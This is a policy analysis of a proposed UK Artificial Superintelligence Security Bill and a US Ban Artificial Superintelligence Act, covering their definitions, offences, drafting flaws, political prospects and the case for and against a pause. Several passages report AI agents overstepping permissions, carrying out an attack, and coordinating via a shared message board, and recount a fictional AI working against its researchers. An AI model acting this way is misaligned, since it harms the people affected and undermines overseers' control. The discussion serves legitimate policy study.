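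Some leading supporters also want things that ControlAI doesn't emphasise. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*) that success for her meant serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat, and guardrails. These goals are compatible with a ban but don't require one.

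Signing has nevertheless led some parliamentarians to do more. By May, ControlAI's briefings had led to 20 public statements on the risk of extinction. With ControlAI's help, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed, proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which 11 other MPs co-sponsored. He introduced ControlAI's bill in September. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included John McDonnell and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, both of whom had signed the milder statement. Evidently, many supporters of regulation were willing to back a ban once ControlAI asked them to.

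This is decent evidence that a signature predicts further public support, but little evidence of whether an MP would vote against party instructions. ControlAI also has far fewer MPs than it would need, as the 46 or so it had in May made up about 7% of the Commons. It is also uncertain how much of the later support is due to its work. All 125 signatures predate the Hugging Face breach, but the letter to Burnham came after a summer of such incidents, which might have persuaded some politicians without any briefing.

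The other campaigns suggest that signatures alone rarely change the law. lgonza and the co-author credit only the Big Ask and the People's Pledge with contributing to legislation or constitutional change, even though they had chosen to study relatively successful campaigns. The Big Ask persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and formed a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May, and those emails led directly to perhaps five to ten signatures.

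Its main weakness may be its limited access to ministers, who control most of the Commons timetable. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show that ministers met the AI industry and its allies about AI at least 530 times, and ControlAI about once. The comparison is not entirely fair, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and had also briefed the Prime Minister's office. But its plan depends on governments eventually agreeing, and Britain's had still not introduced the binding regulation it had promised. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* adds that private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without government backing, rarely become law. Burnham's government has said it does not support this one.

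## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The bill, which ControlAI wrote, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would also restrict work that brings superintelligence closer, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped draft it. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI published the bill on 7 September 2026. Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons the next day.

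ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a 42-clause draft from May. Some details may have changed before September, but the main features survived. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the same definition of superintelligence from the bill as introduced, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". It also describes the same restrictions on precursors, criminal penalties and duty to seek an international agreement.

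### A definition based on power over the state

Under clause 3, an AI system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Nobody has to measure the system's intelligence, which is an advantage over ControlAI's earlier rule against surpassing human intelligence. The system's goals don't matter either, so a machine that had obeyed every order so far would still be illegal if it could disable the army.

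However, the definition may cover systems that fall far short of superintelligence, because it doesn't require them to act on their own. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister told MPs the attack was "enabled using AI tools". If a prosecutor could show that this disruption to the government's work seriously damaged national security, the tools might count as a superintelligence even if people had directed every step.

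A court would probably resist that conclusion, but to do so it would have to set a high bar for "serious damage". Adding the word "autonomously" to clause 3 would be simpler. Sobel's separate amendment on data centres, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes, uses that word to cover only AI that can compromise national security autonomously.

### Precursors and enforcement

Much of the draft bill deals with precursors to superintelligence, because building a system to test whether it could defeat the army would be unsafe. The draft names three types of precursor, each with a list that the Home Secretary could extend by regulation.

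| Type of precursor | What the draft names | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Large providers must record who uses it, how much and, where known, for what purpose |
| Skills | Breaking into computer systems; manipulating people into harmful acts; acquiring money; developing weapons and other high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody may pursue it |

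An ability counts as a precursor skill only if the system can use it without meaningful human control over the important steps. An agent that breaks into a network after a one-line instruction would qualify, but a program that helps a security tester write one command at a time would not.

The draft bill has no licensing system and no limit on computing power, although both were central to ControlAI's earlier plans. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary would choose which compute providers have to keep customer records, starting with the largest. Every provider would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its machines to commit an offence under the bill.

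Clause 25 would let inspectors enter business premises, demand records and test any AI system they found there. They could bar the company from watching the test or keeping its results, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

The Home Secretary could also stop work in two ways. A suspension notice (clause 26) requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the work could contribute to a superintelligence. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction (clause 29) without any breach, if a precursor skill in someone's system is approaching a level that threatens national security. A direction lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A suspension notice has no maximum length, which is odd because the emergency power is more drastic. The draft gives no right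 of appeal against either, so a company would have to ask a court for judicial review. Disobeying either could mean up to two years in prison.

Clause 7 contains the two main offences, which are intentionally doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development, and acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. A court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover while the offence continues. Clause 14 makes intentionally pursuing automated AI research a separate offence with the same penalties.

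### A London laboratory

Suppose a London laboratory with a turnover of £2 billion trains a new coding model. The model becomes much better at breaking into networks without human help, and the laboratory has agents run experiments for the next version.

The model is probably not a superintelligence, because it can't defeat the police or the army. The laboratory could still commit the most serious offence in the draft, because clause 7 also covers facilitating superintelligence. Under clause 7(2), this includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A laboratory that set out to make the model better at hacking independently would therefore break the law, even if it wanted to sell the model to hospitals for testing their security. Clause 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

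If the laboratory only wanted a model that was better at programming, and the hacking ability was a side effect, a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness. This means showing that there was a substantial risk that the work could facilitate a superintelligence, and that the laboratory either failed to consider this risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Clause 8(2) makes the risk easy to establish, because the court presumes it once training has materially improved a precursor skill.

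The case would then depend largely on the laboratory's precautions. Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe these, including filtering harmful material out of training data and making sure training doesn't reward hacking. Ignoring them without a reasonable excuse is an offence in itself. Under clause 8(3), failing to follow them is also enough to establish recklessness if the failure is connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. A laboratory that had followed the precautions and thought carefully about the risk would have a reasonable defence.

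Human approval can determine whether the agents' experiments involve an offence. Agents are doing automated AI research only if they act with "material autonomy". Under clause 6(3), this means that they determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. The laboratory commits no offence by using the agents if a researcher approves every experimental design before they run it, however much of the work they do, but it probably commits one if they choose overnight which experiments to run next. Approval makes no difference to the charge about hacking ability.

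The draft doesn't define "material stage". If agents run 500 experiments in a night, a court could treat the whole night as one stage or each experiment as a separate stage. The draft also doesn't require the approval to be informed. Clause 5(4), on precursor skills, disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6(3) contains nothing similar. A researcher who clicked "approve" 500 times without reading might therefore keep the laboratory within the law, although this would defeat the purpose of the rule.

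The maximum fine would be 10% of £2 billion, or £200 million. The laboratory's average daily turnover is about £5.48 million, so each further day could cost it about £274,000, or £100 million over a year. The draft uses the offender's own turnover and doesn't mention parent companies, so a small British subsidiary of a large American group might face a much lower maximum.

Staff could face prosecution as well. Clause 22 treats anyone who was partly responsible for the offence, or who took part in the work, as having committed it. To avoid conviction, they would have to show that they didn't intend to take part in anything illegal, couldn't reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who had read about the risk could fail on the second point, though the judge would have to consider the engineer's role when sentencing.

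### Would ordinary frontier training be illegal?

The bill would probably criminalise much ordinary commercial AI development. Clause 7(2) has no minimum size and doesn't require intent to build a superintelligence. Read literally, it covers a start-up that deliberately trains an agent to run an online shop by itself, because earning money independently is one of the bill's four skills. It may also cover a company that trains software to design cars with little human direction, because the draft's examples of high-risk technology include vehicles capable of causing physical harm. A prosecutor might never bring such a case, but relying on that would be a large risk for a company because the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

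The presumption in clause 8(2) establishes only the risk, not the fault. But GPT-6 Astra's improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's network simulation suggests that nearly every new frontier model would trigger it. A developer can filter hacking manuals out of training data, but a model that gets better at finding and fixing software flaws will usually get better at exploiting them too. Clause 13(4) addresses this by requiring developers to manage related abilities that could transfer to a precursor skill.

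Under clause 8(4), a judge must consider any extra precautions a developer took, but not those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing one. That exception would mostly cover sandboxes, monitors and shutdown systems, so these usual safeguards would not help a developer much in court.

There is a sensible argument for going this far. If independent hacking and automated research are the likely route to a system nobody can control, a law that applied only to the finished system would come too late. The draft also requires the prescribed precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary to explain to Parliament why they go no further than necessary. These limits apply to the precautions under clause 13 but not to the offences in clause 7. Sobel told MPs that AI promised vast benefits for science, medicine and prosperity, and that superintelligence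 was different. But his bill would restrict AI development much earlier than that distinction suggests, and a developer of general-purpose models could probably comply only by not improving some of the models' most useful abilities.

The bill would also hinder safety research. The automated researchers in Anthropic's August alignment study did the kind of work that clause 6 describes, such as changing how models are trained. A British laboratory could repeat the study only if people approved each material stage. This restriction may be justified, since the same agents could also work on making models more capable. But it is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks alignment can keep pace only with automated help. Clauses 11 and 16 apply the prohibitions to the government as well, with no exception for AISI.

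### Mistakes in the draft

Several cross-references in the May draft are wrong. Most are harmless slips, but a few could change what the law does.

| Clause | What it refers to | What it probably means | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Itself | 6(2) | The test of autonomy has no clear object |
| 6(5) | Regulations under 6(5) | Regulations under 6(4) | Ministers could add new accelerants without first winning a vote in Parliament |
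| 18 and 25(2)(b) | 14(1) | 14, which has no subsections | Doubt about penalties and inspections for automated research |
| 20(1) | 13(7) | 13(9) | The fine for ignoring precautions is attached to a duty of the Home Secretary |
| 34(3)(a) | 36 | 35 | The cited clause doesn't define "reporting period" |

Courts can correct obvious drafting errors, though they are more careful when someone's liberty is at stake. The mistake in clause 6(5) matters most, because each new accelerant would create a crime punishable by life imprisonment.

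Other problems would be harder for a court to fix. Clause 13 defines a "material" improvement in a skill as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but this definition applies only within that clause, so the word is undefined in the far more serious offences of clauses 7 and 8. Whistleblowers would get immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, but the offences of developing a superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who had worked on an illegal project and then reported it might therefore have no immunity for the main offence. The law would also take effect three months after Royal Assent, but ministers would have six months to set up the schemes that protect whistleblowers and companies that report their own accidents.

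ControlAI could correct all of these problems quickly, and parliamentary committees exist partly to find them. The problems are little evidence of whether the policy is right, but they suggest that the May text was not ready to become criminal law.

### Work done abroad

If the London laboratory rented a data centre in Texas but kept its researchers in London, clause 38 would still apply, because a substantial part of the technical and organisational work would take place in Britain. If it moved the whole project to Texas, it would commit no offence. The clause is less clear if only the directors remain in London. It covers a person who directs "the carrying out of those activities in the United Kingdom", which could mean either that the directing takes place in Britain or that the activities do.

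An American company that did all its research and training in the United States could therefore improve a model's hacking ability as much as it liked and sell the model in Britain, as long as the model was not a superintelligence. British customers could then use systems that British laboratories were not allowed to build. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would have far more to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

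Supporters know that a national ban can't stop foreign companies, so clause 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to seek an international prohibition, though not to obtain one. Clause 33 would require a ministerial meeting on the subject at least once every six months. The draft requires Britain to engage only with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Discussions with China would be left to the Home Secretary's judgement.

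The former defence secretary Lord Browne argues for the same order in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, with a British ban first and then a coalition of states. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepts that his bill may not deliver an international agreement on its own, but he expects it to make the government confront the threat. He also cites Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientific officer, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. That "yet" leaves room for building it later, but the draft bill contains no condition for ending the ban. Even if researchers learned to control a superintelligence, only a later Act of Parliament could lift the ban.

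### The Lords debate of January 2026

Peers had already argued about whether Britain should take the lead. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that ten peers spoke before the minister replied. Five supported a moratorium or prohibition, and Baroness Neville-Jones thought one desirable but impossible while President Trump was in office.

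Hunt's best example was the Warnock committee, which proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, when embryos could be kept alive in the lab for only two days. Britain settled the question before the technology arrived, and its rule helped set a global standard. But embryo researchers were not competing for military power or spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead of each other. The example shows early rules can spread, but it is weak evidence that a rule on superintelligence would.

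Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the strongest argument against Britain acting alone. He said that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would be easier to hide. If the first to build it wins everything, he argued, Britain would be restricting itself while hostile groups carried on. He overestimates how easily the work could be hidden at present, since frontier training still needs vast numbers of specialised chips. North Korea and al-Qaeda are very unlikely to overtake the American companies soon. His argument would be stronger if applied to China, or to a future in which better algorithms need far fewer chips.

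He also assumed that the winner would control what it had built. Hunt and others denied this, and if they are right, being first is no advantage. Much of the disagreement about a unilateral ban is over this point.

Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, but he wanted ministers to consult on regulating general-purpose AI and to consider whether the law should force companies to let AISI test their models. Such a law would be a much smaller step than Sobel's bill, and would fill an obvious gap, because AISI depends on voluntary agreements.

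Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, since they understand their own sectors best. She said that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that cooperation with the companies was the best way to proceed. She would not speculate about legislation. She ended by arguing that being competitive in AI would keep Britain "safest of all".

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. A more practical objection now is that oversight at the point of use could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were part of an internal test and had no customer.

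### Government policy since the debate

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Sobel quoted this promise in a 2025 LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, and blamed the delay in fulfilling it on competing priorities. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced such a law.

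Ministers took the possibility of superintelligence seriously but did not change their policy. In February, Lord Leong told peers that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). In May, when an MP asked for enforceable rules on advanced AI, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited regulation at the point of use and new powers over chatbots (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). On 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by mentioning a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

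The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Three days later, it rejected emergency shutdown powers on the grounds that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The same objection applies to a British ban. It is correct, but it also applies to most national laws on dangerous technology, and it gives no reason to leave laboratories in London unregulated.

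The government then became noticeably more worried. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. That month, Narayan said that an AI breach of Britain's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable". On 18 November, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the law, including the lack of a legal power to examine models, of controls on training and internal use, and of a power to stop dangerous work. Sobel's draft would fill these three gaps, but a government could also fill them without banning anything.

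Burnham went further on 30 November, telling a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" because recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He had also acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

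His response is mainly diplomatic. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a Cabinet committee on AI and a proposed "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. He wants four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
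- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham now describes the danger much as Sobel does, and says humans must always keep control of AI systems. Clause 6(3) would turn part of that principle into law by requiring a person to approve each stage of AI research. In his own plan so far, Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies could ignore the guardrails without penalty until they become law or a binding agreement.

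### The bill's chances

The bill is very unlikely to become law. Sobel appears to have introduced it under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a bill but gives it no priority for later debate. Most such bills are at the end of the list for debate on a Friday. If MPs don't reach one before time runs out, a single objection is enough to block it. An earlier private member's bill on AI, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), has no recorded progress beyond its first reading in the House of Lords.

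The Commons had scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first full debate, for 13 November, according to Mondaq, but it probably didn't take place. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a forthcoming debate led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP. His debate wouldn't have been the first if MPs had just debated a ban on superintelligence.

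Parts of the bill are more likely to become law than the whole. The government is taking its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament, and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Narayan said in October he would explore strengthening it. He was talking about protecting hospitals and utilities, not restricting what developers build. Still, compulsory access to models for AISI or a duty to report incidents would fit Burnham's guardrails and need no definition of superintelligence. The ban itself would require the government to stop much of the frontier research done in Britain while American companies continued theirs, and Burnham has given no sign that he would do that.

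## The US bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI

Most of the companies that a British ban couldn't reach are American, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to them directly. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and published the full text on 23 September, when Sanders introduced it in the Senate. Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

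### The ban, the pause and the new department

The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligence. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that it would also prohibit owning or funding one. Like the British bill, it also covers precursors, which HK01 lists as the abilities to evade shutdown commands, carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, help design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursively self-improve.

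The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which generally means any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, fine-tune it (adapt it through further training), or deploy it if it had not yet been released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules.

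The President would appoint the department's secretary, and a committee of experts would advise the department. After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and its approval before deploying them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

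Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside any company. Other employees would face a 10-year ban from the industry. This is much more lenient to junior staff than the British draft, under which an engineer could face life imprisonment. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forcing a company to dissolve and cancelling its charter. This would be unusual for the federal government, since most American companies get their charters from a state.

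### Would GPT-6 Astra be illegal?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Whether Astra would count as a superintelligence depends heavily on which of the sponsors' two definitions applies.

The early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". The release's wording would therefore exclude a system that only matches human performance, though a court would apply the full text of the law rather than either summary.

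Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose an official divides mental work into 20 domains, such as law, programming and medical diagnosis, and tests Astra in each. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is realistic for a model that is much better at some things than others.

| Astra compared with | Domains where it at least matches people | Domains where it exceeds them | Early definition | Later definition |
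|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average adult | 17 | 15 | Banned | Banned |
| A typical professional in the field | 12 | 8 | Probably banned | Allowed |
| The best specialist in the field | 4 | 2 | Probably allowed | Allowed |

If the comparison is with professionals, the change in definition determines whether OpenAI may sell its flagship model or must destroy it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that Astra doesn't meet even the early definition, because AI systems still failed about 60% of the ten-hour freelance jobs in the test Christiano cited in November.

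The early definition's phrase about easy modification means it would count the abilities Astra has without its cyber classifiers, since OpenAI and AISI both switched those off for testing. If the law counted only what the product does as sold, a company could build a system with prohibited abilities and keep it legal by adding a filter. Someone might later remove the filter or steal the model without it.

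Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity. The early version gives overthrowing or "undermining" the US government as an example, while the later version mentions only overthrowing it. There is no good evidence that Astra could do this, although a prosecutor might argue that a model able to disable several federal agencies could undermine the government.

Even under the later definition, the rule on precursors could apply to Astra. If the rule prohibits the ability to carry out cyberattacks, Astra almost certainly violates it, given its record in AISI's network simulation. The same would be true of any model that is good at finding security flaws. If the rule covers only a tendency to attack without permission, whether Astra violates it depends on the test. Astra overstepped about thirty times as often under AISI's vague instructions as under its clear ones, so an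 official would have to decide which rate is relevant and how low it must be. The narrower definition of superintelligence is an improvement, but it would give OpenAI little protection if the rule on precursors remained broad.

### When the pause would begin and end

The computing threshold is easier to apply. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The pause would therefore cover nearly every frontier model since then, including Astra. The secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which could help if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

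OpenAI could keep selling Astra during the pause because it had already released the model. But it couldn't fine-tune Astra, even to correct dangerous behavior, unless the law made an exception for repairs. If the pause had begun in July, it would have prevented the retraining that Anthropic used to reduce biased reasoning in its models. The rule would also affect people who don't build frontier models. Meta says it used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that anyone can download. A university that adapted this model to answer questions about local history would violate the pause, even if the work took very little computing power.

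The pause could end once the department had hired its staff and written its rules, even if nobody knew how to control a more capable model. An administration that disliked the law could appoint a small staff, issue weak rules and end the pause within months. One that wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. Even a government willing to meet the condition might take years, because few large agencies ever fill every post. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until July 2013.

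A better condition would specify the rules that must be in force and the tests a developer must pass, and set a date for Congress to renew the pause or let it lapse. Applying it would still require judgement, but a staffing decision would no longer determine when companies may train the next generation of models.

### The case for a pause

The most familiar argument for a pause is that safety research needs more time. Nobody yet has an adequate method for controlling a superintelligence, and governments have barely begun to build institutions that could restrain one. If the necessary research takes six years and a superintelligence is three years away, a three-year pause could allow the research to be finished in time. But a pause helps only if safety researchers can keep working while AI capabilities don't advance.

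A takeover would also be worse than a delay, because people might never recover from it. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, but has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that eliminates all of them. A one-year pause would lose 2% of the benefits. That loss is worth accepting if the pause cuts the risk from 10% to about 8%, and a smaller cut is enough if we also count the harm a catastrophe would do to people's existing lives. Someone can therefore support a pause without thinking disaster is likely, though this example doesn't show that a pause would reduce the risk by that much.

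Supporters add that governments should develop the ability to stop AI training before they need it. In July, OpenAI's staff took nine days to identify their own agents as the source of an attack. A government that had never stopped a training run would probably do no better in its first emergency, when it would have to find the right data centres, establish its legal authority and overcome a company's objections all at once.

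Governments may also need to impose the pause because companies may be unwilling to stop alone. In 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists asked laboratories to pause for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. No major laboratory paused. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop. Amodei made a similar conditional statement in February. If each company would stop provided the others did, a law could give all the American companies that assurance. It couldn't do the same for Chinese companies, so the bill would also make it American policy to seek an international agreement.

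Some employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

### The cost of waiting, and whether to brake late

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake" on the day the sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The pause would sacrifice less of this than he suggests, since released models would remain available and many specialised scientific models fall well below 10²⁵ operations. His objection is much stronger against the permanent ban, which would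 give up any benefits of a safe superintelligence even after someone had learned to build one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, makes the best case against a long delay. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, as everyone alive today eventually will. If a superintelligence could cure disease and slow ageing, many people would die in each year of delay who could have been saved. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to move quickly until AI is very capable, then pause briefly before full deployment.

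His conclusion depends on the possibility of very long, healthy lives and on leaving future generations out of the calculation. Someone who gives either assumption less weight should accept a longer delay. But he makes a good point that researchers can learn more about a dangerous system when they have something close to it to study, so a year's pause near the end of development may be more useful than a year's pause now.

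*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, shows what a late slowdown might involve. In one of its two endings, researchers find evidence that their most advanced system is working against them. A committee of company leaders and officials cuts off the shared memory that the system's copies use to coordinate, then returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The project solves alignment in time, but a small group ends up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues didn't offer this ending as a recommendation, and in July 2026 they published a plan for a slower course.

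Pausing late works only if somebody recognises the right moment and can act on it. In the story, the researchers catch the system, but in June 2026 OpenAI's staff saw agents using a shared message board and let the run continue. Sanders and Casar would avoid this problem by pausing early, which would lose more time but wouldn't depend on a company noticing a warning and reporting it.

### What happens when development restarts

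Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, and that companies would use all of this progress at once when the pause ended. Researchers call this problem an overhang.

Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. After a two-year pause, the same budget would pay for a training run with eight times the effective computing power. Without a pause, developers would have made this gain in smaller steps, with a chance to find problems between them. They would also have gone further, because their budgets would probably have grown too. An overhang therefore makes the first step after a pause more dangerous, but it doesn't make AI more advanced than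 it would have been without the pause.

The size of the overhang is uncertain. Companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use, and many new methods come from large experiments that the pause would forbid. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear example. The department could also use its power to approve advanced models to make companies restart gradually. In this example, they could use up the eightfold gain in three doublings, with safety tests between them. Companies with idle data centres would press the department to go faster.

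Belrose also argued that alignment researchers learn by working on the most capable models, so a pause would slow them down too. The sponsors have no good answer to this if their bill prohibits all fine-tuning of advanced models. But researchers still can't reliably explain or correct the behaviour of existing models, so they would have years of useful work if the law let them experiment on those.

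### Power in the hands of a regulator

The new department could decide which companies may train advanced models, disable their products and shut them down for good. A President could use this power to reward allies or to keep the best systems for the government. The danger is greater in a cabinet department because the President can fire its secretary at will.

As supporters can point out, a few executives now make these decisions with less public scrutiny, but that doesn't justify giving the same power to one politician. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Congress could copy this arrangement and let companies appeal to a court, though this would slow decisions. It could still give officials a short-lived emergency power for cases that can't wait.

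These objections weaken the bill more than they weaken the case for a pause. That case is good if the pause allows safety research, ends when safety conditions are met, and lets development restart in steps. According to published accounts, the Sanders and Casar bill does the first two poorly and would leave the third to the department.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would lift the prohibition only if there were a "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong support from the public. More than 100,000 people have signed it.

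The signatories vary widely in their politics and professions. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

Many politicians could support the statement more easily than the bill. The statement leaves existing models alone and sets conditions for lifting its prohibition on superintelligence, so it proposes a pause rather than a permanent ban. But the conditions are vague. Hinton and Yann LeCun have studied neural networks for decades and still disagree about the danger, so a requirement for near-unanimity might never be met. A simple majority could approve a system that a third of experts thought might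 kill everyone. The statement also doesn't define superintelligence precisely enough for an official to apply the definition. Signing it is evidence of concern about superintelligence, but not of support for a new department, a limit of 10²⁵ operations or 20-year sentences.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls generally find that Americans prefer caution, but the level of support varies with the question.

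| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Whether people support or oppose a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How developers should proceed with expert-level and superhuman AI | 64% say superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never happen; 5% favour fast, unregulated development |

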